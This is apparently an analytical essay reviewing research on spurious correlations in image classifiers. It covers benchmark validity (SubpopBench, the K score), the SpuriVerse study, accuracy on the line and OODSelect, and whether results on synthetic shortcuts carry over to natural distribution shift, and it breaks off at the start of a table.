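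GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recognised objects in 88.0 per cent of photographs with the most influential cue and 67.6 per cent of those without it. Hosseini and colleagues found significant gaps in all five models they tested, including the more recent Qwen-3.5-9B. Picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates its size, although the researchers checked the results against random rankings. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or darker than one in a street, so the missing street may not explain the whole difference.

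### The cost of a labelled validation set

A reasonable defence of methods that use group labels only for validation is that anyone who cares about a particular failure can label a few hundred images. *Just Train Twice* tested how few labelled images are enough by tuning its method, JTT, on smaller validation sets.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
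|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth of the CelebA validation set is 993, of which only about nine show blond men. Labelling that many images takes little work compared with labelling a training set.

The Waterbirds figure is somewhat optimistic, because the balanced validation set has about 13 waterbirds on land among those 119 images. A random sample with the training set's proportions would need about 1,100 images to contain as many. Most projects could still afford to label that many, but not if each label requires a radiologist.

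Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods already use group-labelled data to choose their settings. They argue that anyone who has such data should use it to find a better model, as DFR does, instead of only tuning with it. On this view, a method that tunes with labelled validation images should have to beat DFR and well-tuned ERM with the same labels. JTT falls short of DFR on both image datasets, scoring 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.1 on CelebA, against DFR's 92.9 and 88.3.

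The defence works only for an attribute someone has already identified, and *Just Train Twice* acknowledges that identifying it may be difficult in real applications. Alloula and colleagues found that labels for the wrong attribute cannot replace labels for the right one.

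## Whether the benchmarks agree and what makes one valid

DFR beats JTT on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but a method that leads on these two datasets may not lead on others. Bell and colleagues took the worst-group scores that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench and calculated how the methods' scores correlated between each pair of datasets. They used Pearson's *r*, which is positive when scores on two datasets tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0 per cent, and the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7 per cent.

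Saturation does not explain this, because the methods' scores vary about equally on the two datasets (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). Bell and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure different things and that some may not be valid tests of how well a method handles a spurious correlation.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

The correlations depend heavily on single methods. Recalculated from the 19 methods in the published tables, *r* is 0.38 between Waterbirds and CelebA and −0.15 between Waterbirds and NICO++. Leaving out MMD, which makes features look alike across groups and scored only 24.4 per cent on CelebA, raises the correlation with CelebA to 0.70. Leaving out DFR changes the correlation with NICO++ to 0.18. The 95 per cent interval around −0.15 runs from about −0.57 to 0.33, so the data do not show that Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree.

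Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement in WILDS, but Yang and colleagues note that the WILDS paper tested only four methods. With four data points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Noise also lowers agreement in a predictable way. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations that two benchmarks would have with repeats of themselves, then

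$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

If two benchmarks each had a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation would be only 0.5 even if their true scores agreed perfectly. Noise also makes agreement hard to measure in studies of other kinds of AI benchmark. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) acknowledges that a benchmark can look unique because it is noisy. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the 95 per cent intervals for agreement between language-model benchmarks were typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide.

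Bell and colleagues retrained the SubpopBench methods for their own analysis, which gives a rough check on reliability. The methods had group labels for training in both sets of results below.

| Dataset | Method | Yang and colleagues (%) | Bell and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| Waterbirds | Resampling | 77.7 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 86.9 | 86.7 |
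| Waterbirds | LISA | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| NICO++ | Group DRO | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| NICO++ | Resampling | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| NICO++ | Focal loss | 36.7 | 37.8 |

LISA came first on Waterbirds in the second study, so DFR must have scored at most 87.0 per cent. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images a network already classifies confidently, came first on NICO++ after tying for 15th place out of 19 in the first study. Yang and colleagues chose settings by test accuracy for these tables, while Bell and colleagues used validation accuracy, so not all of the change is random. But a ranking that changes this much is a poor guide for choosing a method.

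### The smallest groups in NICO++

The NICO++ scores in the second study are 33.33, 35.56 and 37.78 per cent, or 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Averaging three training runs, each tested on the same group of 15 photographs, would produce scores in steps of 1/45. Some groups in SubpopBench's version have fewer than the intended 50 test images, but Yang and colleagues do not give the size of the smallest group.

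Various methods had worst-group scores of exactly 25.0, 33.3 or 40.0 per cent, with no variation between runs. A single group could produce all three scores only if its size were a multiple of 60, but the maximum size is 50, so the worst score must come from at least two different groups, depending on the method. Fifteen is a plausible size for one of them, though not for the group that gave 25.0 per cent.

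In a group of 15 photographs, one photograph changes the score of a single run by 6.7 points, and an accuracy of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 25 points. Methods tested on the same photographs share some of this random error, but their ranking still depends on very few images. The clearest example is CRT and a near-identical variant that reweights the data instead of resampling them. Their average accuracies on NICO++ were 85.2 and 85.0 per cent, but CRT had the highest worst-group score of all 19 methods (43.3 per cent) and the variant had the lowest (23.3 per cent).

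DFR's low position reflects a real weakness, because its average accuracy was also the lowest, at 75.6 per cent against 84.5 for ERM. DFR fits its last layer on a validation set, which has about 145 images per class in NICO++ and about 600 in Waterbirds. Balancing NICO++'s hundreds of groups may leave even fewer. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, so that DFR balanced only the classes, it had the highest score on both datasets, and the disagreement that Bell and colleagues start from disappeared.

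### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. The first, ERM failure, is that ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), must produce a network that is less accurate on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. They measure this by the standard deviation of the network's accuracy across groups. The second, discriminative power, is that different methods must get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

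The third requirement is convergent validity, a term from measurement theory. A benchmark should agree with benchmarks that measure something similar and disagree with those that do not. To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues propose comparing how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation.

The mutual information between attribute and label, which SubpopBench uses, is not enough to predict how much a network will rely on the attribute, because it depends only on how often the two occur together. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the background labels and the mutual information would stay the same, but a network would no longer have a background to use. The mutual information would also stay the same if noise covered the birds instead, but the birds would be harder to recognise and a network would have to rely more on the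 background.

### The difficulty score K

To take these factors into account, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One version uses ERM. The other uses reweighting by group, which penalises the use of the shortcut. They then compare how well the two versions predict the labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of that group, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ are the reweighted and ERM networks. Suppose the group is waterbirds on land, and for a typical image the ERM network gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 while the reweighted network gives it 0.75. The ratio is 3.75 and its natural logarithm is 1.32, the value reported for Waterbirds. (This treats $K$ as an average per image, which it probably is, given the size of the published values.) A $K$ of zero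 means reweighting made no difference, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse.

The table gives $K$ and the measures for the three requirements. Convergent validity is how much agreement with other benchmarks falls per unit of difference in $K$, so higher is better.

| Dataset | $K$ | Spread across groups, ERM (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
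| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
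| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | | |

Bell and colleagues judge that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. They do not set cut-offs. MetaShift passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.95 points and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16, a small difference for deciding whether a benchmark is valid. CelebA passes all three requirements, but they reject it on ethical grounds.

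Two of these datasets were built for the study as checks. Citybirds uses the Waterbirds script, but its backgrounds are city (streets and city centres) and countryside (farms and fields) instead of water and land. Its group sizes and $K$ are the same as those of Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants also has the same group sizes, so its mutual information is as high, but its spurious attribute is whether the photograph was taken in Asia or Europe. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not distinguish the two continents, so the shortcut is nearly useless and $K$ is only 0.22.

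They also altered the existing datasets. Strengthening the correlation raised $K$ on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$ and adding noise to the birds raised it, as intended. When there was no correlation, background noise did not lower $K$. These results support $K$ as a better measure than mutual information, at least for datasets like Waterbirds.

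### What else K measures

Some of the other values are harder to interpret. CheXpert has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds, although its labels are almost uncorrelated with the recorded attributes. Its classes are very imbalanced, and group DRO helps a lot even when given only class labels. Reweighting by group also gives more weight to rare classes, so $K$ counts difficulty from class imbalance as if it came from a spurious correlation. The low score of Animals vs. Plants, which is as imbalanced as Waterbirds, suggests that this effect can be small when the task is easy. The effect is probably larger for CelebA, where blond people of either gender are rare.

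ImageNetBG scores −0.01 because of how SubpopBench sets up the dataset. Its groups are its classes, which are all the same size, so every image gets the same weight and the reweighted network is just a second ERM network. Yang and colleagues report identical scores for ERM and reweighting, which confirms this. $K$ was therefore bound to be about zero, however much the networks relied on backgrounds. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests need well-defined group labels, so their verdict applies to this version of the dataset, not to its photographs.

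$K$ is also reliable only if reweighting removes the shortcut. If the reweighted network still uses it, both networks do badly on the worst group and $K$ is close to zero even though the shortcut does harm. This may have happened with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious attribute. In Yang and colleagues' tables, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8 to only 68.8 per cent, while group DRO reached 76.0.

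Bell and colleagues recalculated $K$ with group DRO instead of reweighting, and the two versions correlated at 0.97. This is reassuring for most of the datasets, but the comparison included many altered copies of Waterbirds and CelebA, on which both methods work, so the high overall correlation could hide an exception. Changing the learning rate or batch size also made little difference, though Bell and colleagues left NICO++ out of the batch-size test because its training was unstable.

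The verdict on MultiNLI has another problem. The study has only two text datasets, and a single comparison is not enough to fit a line, so MultiNLI's convergent validity must rest partly on comparisons with image datasets. But Bell and colleagues say that $K$ is not comparable between image and language networks.

### Choosing a method from the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by finding the valid benchmark whose $K$ is closest to the dataset's and using the method that did best there. They compared this with using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy on eight image datasets. CBLoss is a form of reweighting that accounts for the diminishing value of extra images.

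| Dataset | Group DRO (%) | Resampling (%) | Nearest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy of that method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds, reweighting | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52 |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | Coloured MNIST, LISA | 72.31 |
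| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift, resampling | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds, reweighting | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++, focal loss | 59.25 |

Bell and colleagues count the nearest benchmark's method as the best on five of the eight datasets, but it only tied with resampling on one of them, NICO++, and led by 0.1 points on the coloured digits. Averaged over all eight, it beat group DRO by 0.35 points, while resampling beat group DRO by 0.83, so discarding invalid benchmarks helped more than looking for a similar one. Most of the difference comes from MetaShift, where the nearest benchmark's method was 7.7 points worse than resampling.

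Dollar Street is the most realistic test because it is not a standard spurious-correlation benchmark. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and earlier research found that image classifiers do worse on photographs from outside the West. The task has 42 classes, and the groups are geographic regions. The recipe gained 0.6 points over group DRO, but the published table gives no margins of error. If the two methods made independent errors, detecting a difference that small would take more than 50,000 test images in the worst region. It would take fewer if they tended to fail on the same photographs.

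The recommendation also came from NICO++, where focal loss scored 17/45 and resampling 16/45. If the group did have 15 photographs, one more mistake by focal loss in three runs would have left the two tied. Dollar Street is therefore weak evidence that $K$ can match a method to a dataset. Bell and colleagues more usefully take Dollar Street's low $K$ as a sign that methods for spurious correlations may be the wrong remedy for its regional differences.

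Even if the recipe worked, few people could use it. Calculating $K$ requires group labels for the training and test data, and the score becomes unreliable when many of those labels are wrong. Someone with reliable labels could instead try several methods and compare their worst-group accuracy. The recipe would save computing time, since $K$ needs only two trained networks, but it would not reduce the labelling.

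### Agreement between flawed benchmarks

Two benchmarks can agree because they share a defect. Citybirds reuses the birds in Waterbirds, so it presumably also contains landbirds labelled as waterbirds. Networks that learned to recognise birds in pretraining also have an advantage on both. Because the two benchmarks have the same $K$, their close agreement raises the convergent validity of each, but it cannot show that either measures reliance on backgrounds correctly.

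The test is also partly circular. $K$ is high when reweighting helps, and many of the methods in SubpopBench are forms of reweighting or resampling. Datasets with a similar $K$ will tend to rank these methods alike whether or not a spurious correlation is the reason they help. A stricter test would also check that a benchmark ranks methods differently from benchmarks that have, say, the same class imbalance but no shortcut. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both kinds of check to 56 AI benchmarks and excludes those with unreliable model rankings. That exclusion would be a sensible first step here too, and it would probably rule out NICO++.

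Later research adds the requirement that the test data change the spurious correlation in a way that harms the model. On many benchmarks for new environments, models more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data, and ERM often does best. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this happens because the test sets do not meet this requirement. Such a test cannot measure the benefit of removing a shortcut. Requiring ERM to fail would not always catch the problem, since an ERM network may do badly on one group for another reason, such as unfamiliar scenery.

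Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling very different test images can also hide the harm, producing this same link between accuracy on familiar and new data. They propose OODSelect, a method for finding subsets that the pooled score conceals. Bell and colleagues look for failures only in groups that someone has already labelled, so a benchmark could fail their first requirement because its labels describe the wrong attribute.

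Another way to judge a benchmark is by whether it predicts results on tasks people care about. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) did this for tests of common sense in language models, including versions that researchers had repaired after finding flaws. With one exception, the repaired versions ranked models much as the originals had, and they were not reliably better at predicting performance on other tasks. If the same is true of image benchmarks, correcting the labels in Waterbirds would change the methods' scores more than their ranking.

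## Whether results on synthetic shortcuts predict behaviour under natural shift

A researcher who tests a method on Waterbirds usually hopes that the result applies beyond birds pasted onto forests. The step from such a test to ordinary photographs combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Networks that take planted shortcuts also take natural ones.
- A method that removes a planted shortcut also helps under natural shift.
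- Models that rank higher on synthetic tests rank higher on natural ones.

### Natural shortcuts in trained models

The claim about networks has the most support. The image tagger that missed cows on beaches and the pneumonia network that responded to a metal token used shortcuts that no experimenter had planted. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar case in which a network trained to detect collapsed lungs relied on chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosing the condition, so the network could miss undiagnosed patients.

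*Escaping the SpuriVerse* searched for such cases more systematically. The researchers gave 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. It got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain and what the misleading cue was. This left 1,717 candidates, of which human annotators accepted 194.

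To check each cue, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene in which the original answer was correct, one with the cue and one without. For a weather question with the answer "sunny", one scene might include a person holding an umbrella. An image generator made ten images of each scene. The researchers kept a cue if it lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models, and 124 cues passed. For each of these, the benchmark, SpuriVerse, includes the original image and the ten generated images with the cue.

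Some of these cues may have passed by chance, because thirty points is only three pictures out of ten. If a cue had no effect and each model had an even chance of being right on each picture, one model would show a gap that large 13 per cent of the time, and at least one of three independent models would show it about 35 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, roughly 37 of the 124 cues could be chance results. The number would be lower if accuracy was far from 50 per cent or if the three models tended to fail on the same pictures. This makes the human review important, particularly as the published prompt for GPT-4o included the claim that each error "is most likely due to spurious correlation".

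SpuriVerse also uses a broad definition of a spurious correlation. Its largest category, with 37 per cent of the cues, is "visual predominance", in which a model answers about the most prominent figure instead of the one in the question. Another category covers lookalikes, such as a mannequin that a model mistakes for a person. Neither closely resembles a background that correlates with a label. The "object co-occurrence" category, with 33 per cent of the cues, resembles one much more closely.

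The researchers tested 15 models. The table shows eight of them, with ordinary questions from the same source benchmarks for comparison.

| Model | Original images (%) | Generated images with the cue (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
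| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original images. GPT-4o's score there is not comparable with the others' because the researchers selected the questions it got wrong. The other models may share some of GPT-4o's weaknesses, so this selection probably lowers their scores too.

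These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often the much stronger models of late 2026 fail. However, Hosseini and colleagues' results for Qwen-3.5-9B suggest that newer models still had the problem.

Natural shortcuts clearly exist, but a planted one doesn't show how strongly a network will rely on any particular natural cue. In the breast scans of Won and colleagues, equally strong correlations did very different amounts of harm. Bender and colleagues strengthened a natural correlation in ImageNet, between fireboats and the jets of water that often appear in pictures of them. They removed training images of fireboats without a jet and of lifeboats with one, but left the validation and test images unchanged. Comparing networks trained with and without such filtering would show how much of the failure depends on the added strength of the correlation, which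 could help connect the evidence from planted and natural shortcuts.

### The same methods on planted and natural shifts

There is less evidence that methods carry over from synthetic shortcuts to natural shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted correlations in clinical data and tested methods for domain generalisation, or staying accurate in environments absent from training. The methods were significantly better than ERM only when the planted correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied entirely on the planted cue and did worse than chance on test data where the correlation was reversed. Even then, the methods fell well short of an ERM model trained without the cue.

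A method seems most likely to look useful on synthetic datasets with strong correlations. Many natural correlations are weaker, including the one between gender and hair colour in CelebA.

Results on natural shifts are less encouraging, because no method clearly beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) across the DomainBed suite. Either the methods fail on natural shortcuts, or the natural tests contain no shortcut for them to remove.

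*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) gives a reason to favour the second explanation. In common domain generalisation benchmarks such as VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, the features specific to one collection do not correlate strongly with the classes. A network could not have used a collection's style to predict the label, though it may still do worse on an unfamiliar style. Lynch and colleagues make a similar point about FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS. Its test images come from later years than its training images, but the correlation between region and land use does not reverse.

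The training data can also remove the need for a special method, as *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows with coloured digits. The methods it tested did badly on digits with reversed colours when colour predicted the label in the same direction in all the other environments. Adding another environment with the usual direction helped little, but adding one with mostly reversed colours brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. A large natural collection may already contain many such exceptions, in which case a method that excels on a nearly perfect planted correlation would have little left to improve.

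SpuriVerse provides the most direct evidence for transfer. The researchers trained two models further on about 70 per cent of the cue types, then tested them on the original images of about 25 other types.

| Further training on | Llama, unseen types (%) | Qwen, unseen types (%) | Llama, ordinary questions (%) | Qwen, ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
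| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original images with a cue | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with a cue | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen types of cue, even though the test images came from the original benchmarks. It worked better than training on original images, perhaps because there were ten times as many generated ones, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. The researchers conclude that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that some of their normal accuracy comes from shortcuts.

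The models may instead have learned to reject whatever answer first seemed likely. In every training question with a cue, the answer the cue suggests is wrong. Random guessing scores 40.7 per cent, so at least two in five questions must have only two options, and rejecting the suggested one leaves the correct one. This habit would raise scores on unseen types of cue and lower them on ordinary questions, and both of these happened. It cannot easily explain the whole gain, because the models that also trained on ordinary questions kept most of the gain and lost less elsewhere. Generated scenes without the cue would be another good test, because a model that had learned only to reject its first answer would do worse on those too.

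A simple warning in the prompt also helped. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy rose from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent on the original images and fell by about two points on ordinary questions. Llama and Qwen each gained about 14 points on the original images, and neither lost more than a fraction of a point on ordinary questions.

Testing a method on both kinds of shift in one paper does not guarantee a fair comparison. *SAGE* (2026) compares its method with earlier ones on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and photographs of skin lesions, but takes the earlier methods' scores from several different papers. Where code was public, the researchers checked that the image splits, networks and metrics matched. Tuning can still differ between papers, and it greatly affects ERM's score on CelebA. A method could seem to gain more on natural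 data only because the baseline scores for that data came from a paper that did less tuning.

Medical images offer a partial check on whether results on synthetic shortcuts carry over to natural shift. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which performs well on Waterbirds, was less reliable on medical images in Le and colleagues' tests. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) covers a wider range of datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, FMoW and the tissue slides of Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another, so differences in staining could mislead a network even though nobody introduced them deliberately.

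### Accuracy on the line

Whether natural tests can detect a shortcut at all depends on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They measured each model's accuracy on new images of the kind it trained on (in-distribution accuracy) and on images from a different source (out-of-distribution accuracy). When they plotted one against the other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, the models often lay close to a straight line, with out-of-distribution accuracy rising as in-distribution accuracy rose.

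For FMoW, the line explained 98 per cent of the variation between models, even though the out-of-distribution measure was accuracy in the worst region. Changing a model's size, settings or training time usually moved it along the line. The fit was looser for the wildlife cameras in iWildCam, where the line explained 88 per cent of the variation among pretrained models and 54 per cent among models trained from scratch. Camelyon17 was an exception, as models with 95 per cent accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent at a new one.

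The pattern does not imply that harmful spurious correlations are rare, although many researchers have taken it as evidence that they are. In an example invented to illustrate why, classifiers A, B and C distinguish cows from camels. All three use the background to some extent, A the least and C the most. Animal and background match in 95 per cent of training images.

| Classifier | Agreeing images (%) | Conflicting images (%) | In-distribution, 95% agree (%) | New test, 80% agree (%) | New test, 20% agree (%) |
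|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| C | 99 | 10 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 27.8 |

When 80 per cent of the test images match the usual pairing, C is still the most accurate classifier and A the least, so accuracy rises along a line. When only 20 per cent match, the order reverses, although the classifiers and their shortcuts are the same. C stays ahead of A until about 28 per cent of the test images conflict with the usual pairing.

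The example illustrates why *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious correlations if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance and shows that the pattern, called accuracy on the line, disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still show the pattern. For future benchmarks, it suggests looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change a correlation without an experimenter's involvement.

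Salaudeen, who co-wrote that paper, told Stanford HAI that benchmarks with accuracy on the line are inappropriate for uses such as medical diagnosis. That is right for testing whether a model depends on chest tubes, but the pattern can still be useful to a hospital choosing a model. If its future patients resemble the test with 80 per cent agreement, C is the best of the three classifiers on average, though it fails badly on the minority. Keeping only benchmarks where shortcuts do harm also would not show how often such shifts occur, which is already a problem with WILDS.

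A negative relationship between the two accuracies doesn't always have the same cause either. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) added label noise to the training data. On coloured digits, the two accuracies rose together with little noise and moved in opposite directions with more. The same happened on a modified version of FMoW. The positive relationship returned when they stopped training early, before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. According to the paper, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the usual relationship, so wrong labels may partly explain why a benchmark doesn't show it.

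### Failures inside a pooled test set

Better models can have higher accuracy on a test set overall and still do worse on many of its images. In the invented example with 80 per cent agreement, accuracy on the conflicting fifth of the images falls from 60 to 40 to 10 per cent as the models improve. Real datasets rarely label such images, so Salaudeen and colleagues designed OODSelect to find them using only the models' answers.

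They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of a chosen size that minimised the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. To avoid finding patterns peculiar to one set of models, they searched with some models and measured the correlation on others. The table shows the largest subsets they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

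| Dataset | Images in the full test set | Images in the subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

The X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any of a set of conditions. The models were trained on images from four sources and tested on images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all the test images but −0.60 in the selected subset, while random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The selected images also differed from the rest in recorded attributes, including the patients' sex and race and the presence of medical devices. The difference in devices fits the earlier examples of chest tubes and drains, but it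 does not establish which cue the models used.

A subset can show the reversed pattern even when most of its images agree with the usual pairing, so the 77 per cent figure does not mean that a shortcut harms accuracy on 77 per cent of the X-rays. Suppose the invented test with 80 per cent agreement has 1,000 images, 200 of them conflicting. On a subset of those 200 and 300 agreeing images, A, B and C have accuracies of 72, 70 and 63.4 per cent. Half the test set therefore shows the reversed pattern, although only a fifth of the images conflict with the usual pairing. A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy declines across models, not how steeply.

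Wrong test labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the images that models misclassified most often and found a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect is not simply finding difficult or noisy images. The check is useful, but hard, correctly labelled images in that set could hide the effect of mislabelled ones. In an earlier version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that accuracy on the line "is often" a result of pooling different images, but they changed this to "can be" in the conference version. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, especially as the effect was small on PACS.

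The reversal also did not appear in vision-language models that classified the images without further training. Their weakest correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have been trained on neither set of images or, since many of the datasets are public, on both. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, raise the same problem for tests of unfamiliar visual styles. Such tests made sense for networks trained on ImageNet, but web-scale training data cover so many styles that the test styles may already be included.

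### Rankings on synthetic and natural tests

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of whether synthetic tests rank models in the same order as natural ones. It covers 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, everyday objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring frames of videos. The synthetic ones included noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to make a model fail.

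Because of accuracy on the line, a model can score better on a shifted test just by being more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

A model's effective robustness is $\text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$, where $\text{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the ordinary test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another from 90 to 76. Suppose standard models with 80 and 90 per cent ordinary accuracy score 68 and 80 per cent on the shifted test. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4, although the second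 is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

A method can score well on effective robustness and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes. On one of the video tests, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 networks, averaged −8.5 points, so they were less accurate on the shifted images than the same networks with ordinary training.

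Robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted effective robustness on the new ImageNet-style photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. No synthetic test consistently predicted the results on natural shifts, though some did better than others. Most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on the natural tests. Training on much larger datasets sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the accuracy loss on the new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

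Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with four new natural tests. One has 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and another has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with the blurry photographs. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 on the renditions and on photographs of shopfronts, for which the training images came from North America.

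| Added to training | ImageNet photographs, error (%) | Renditions, error (%) | Familiar shopfronts, error (%) | French shopfronts, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
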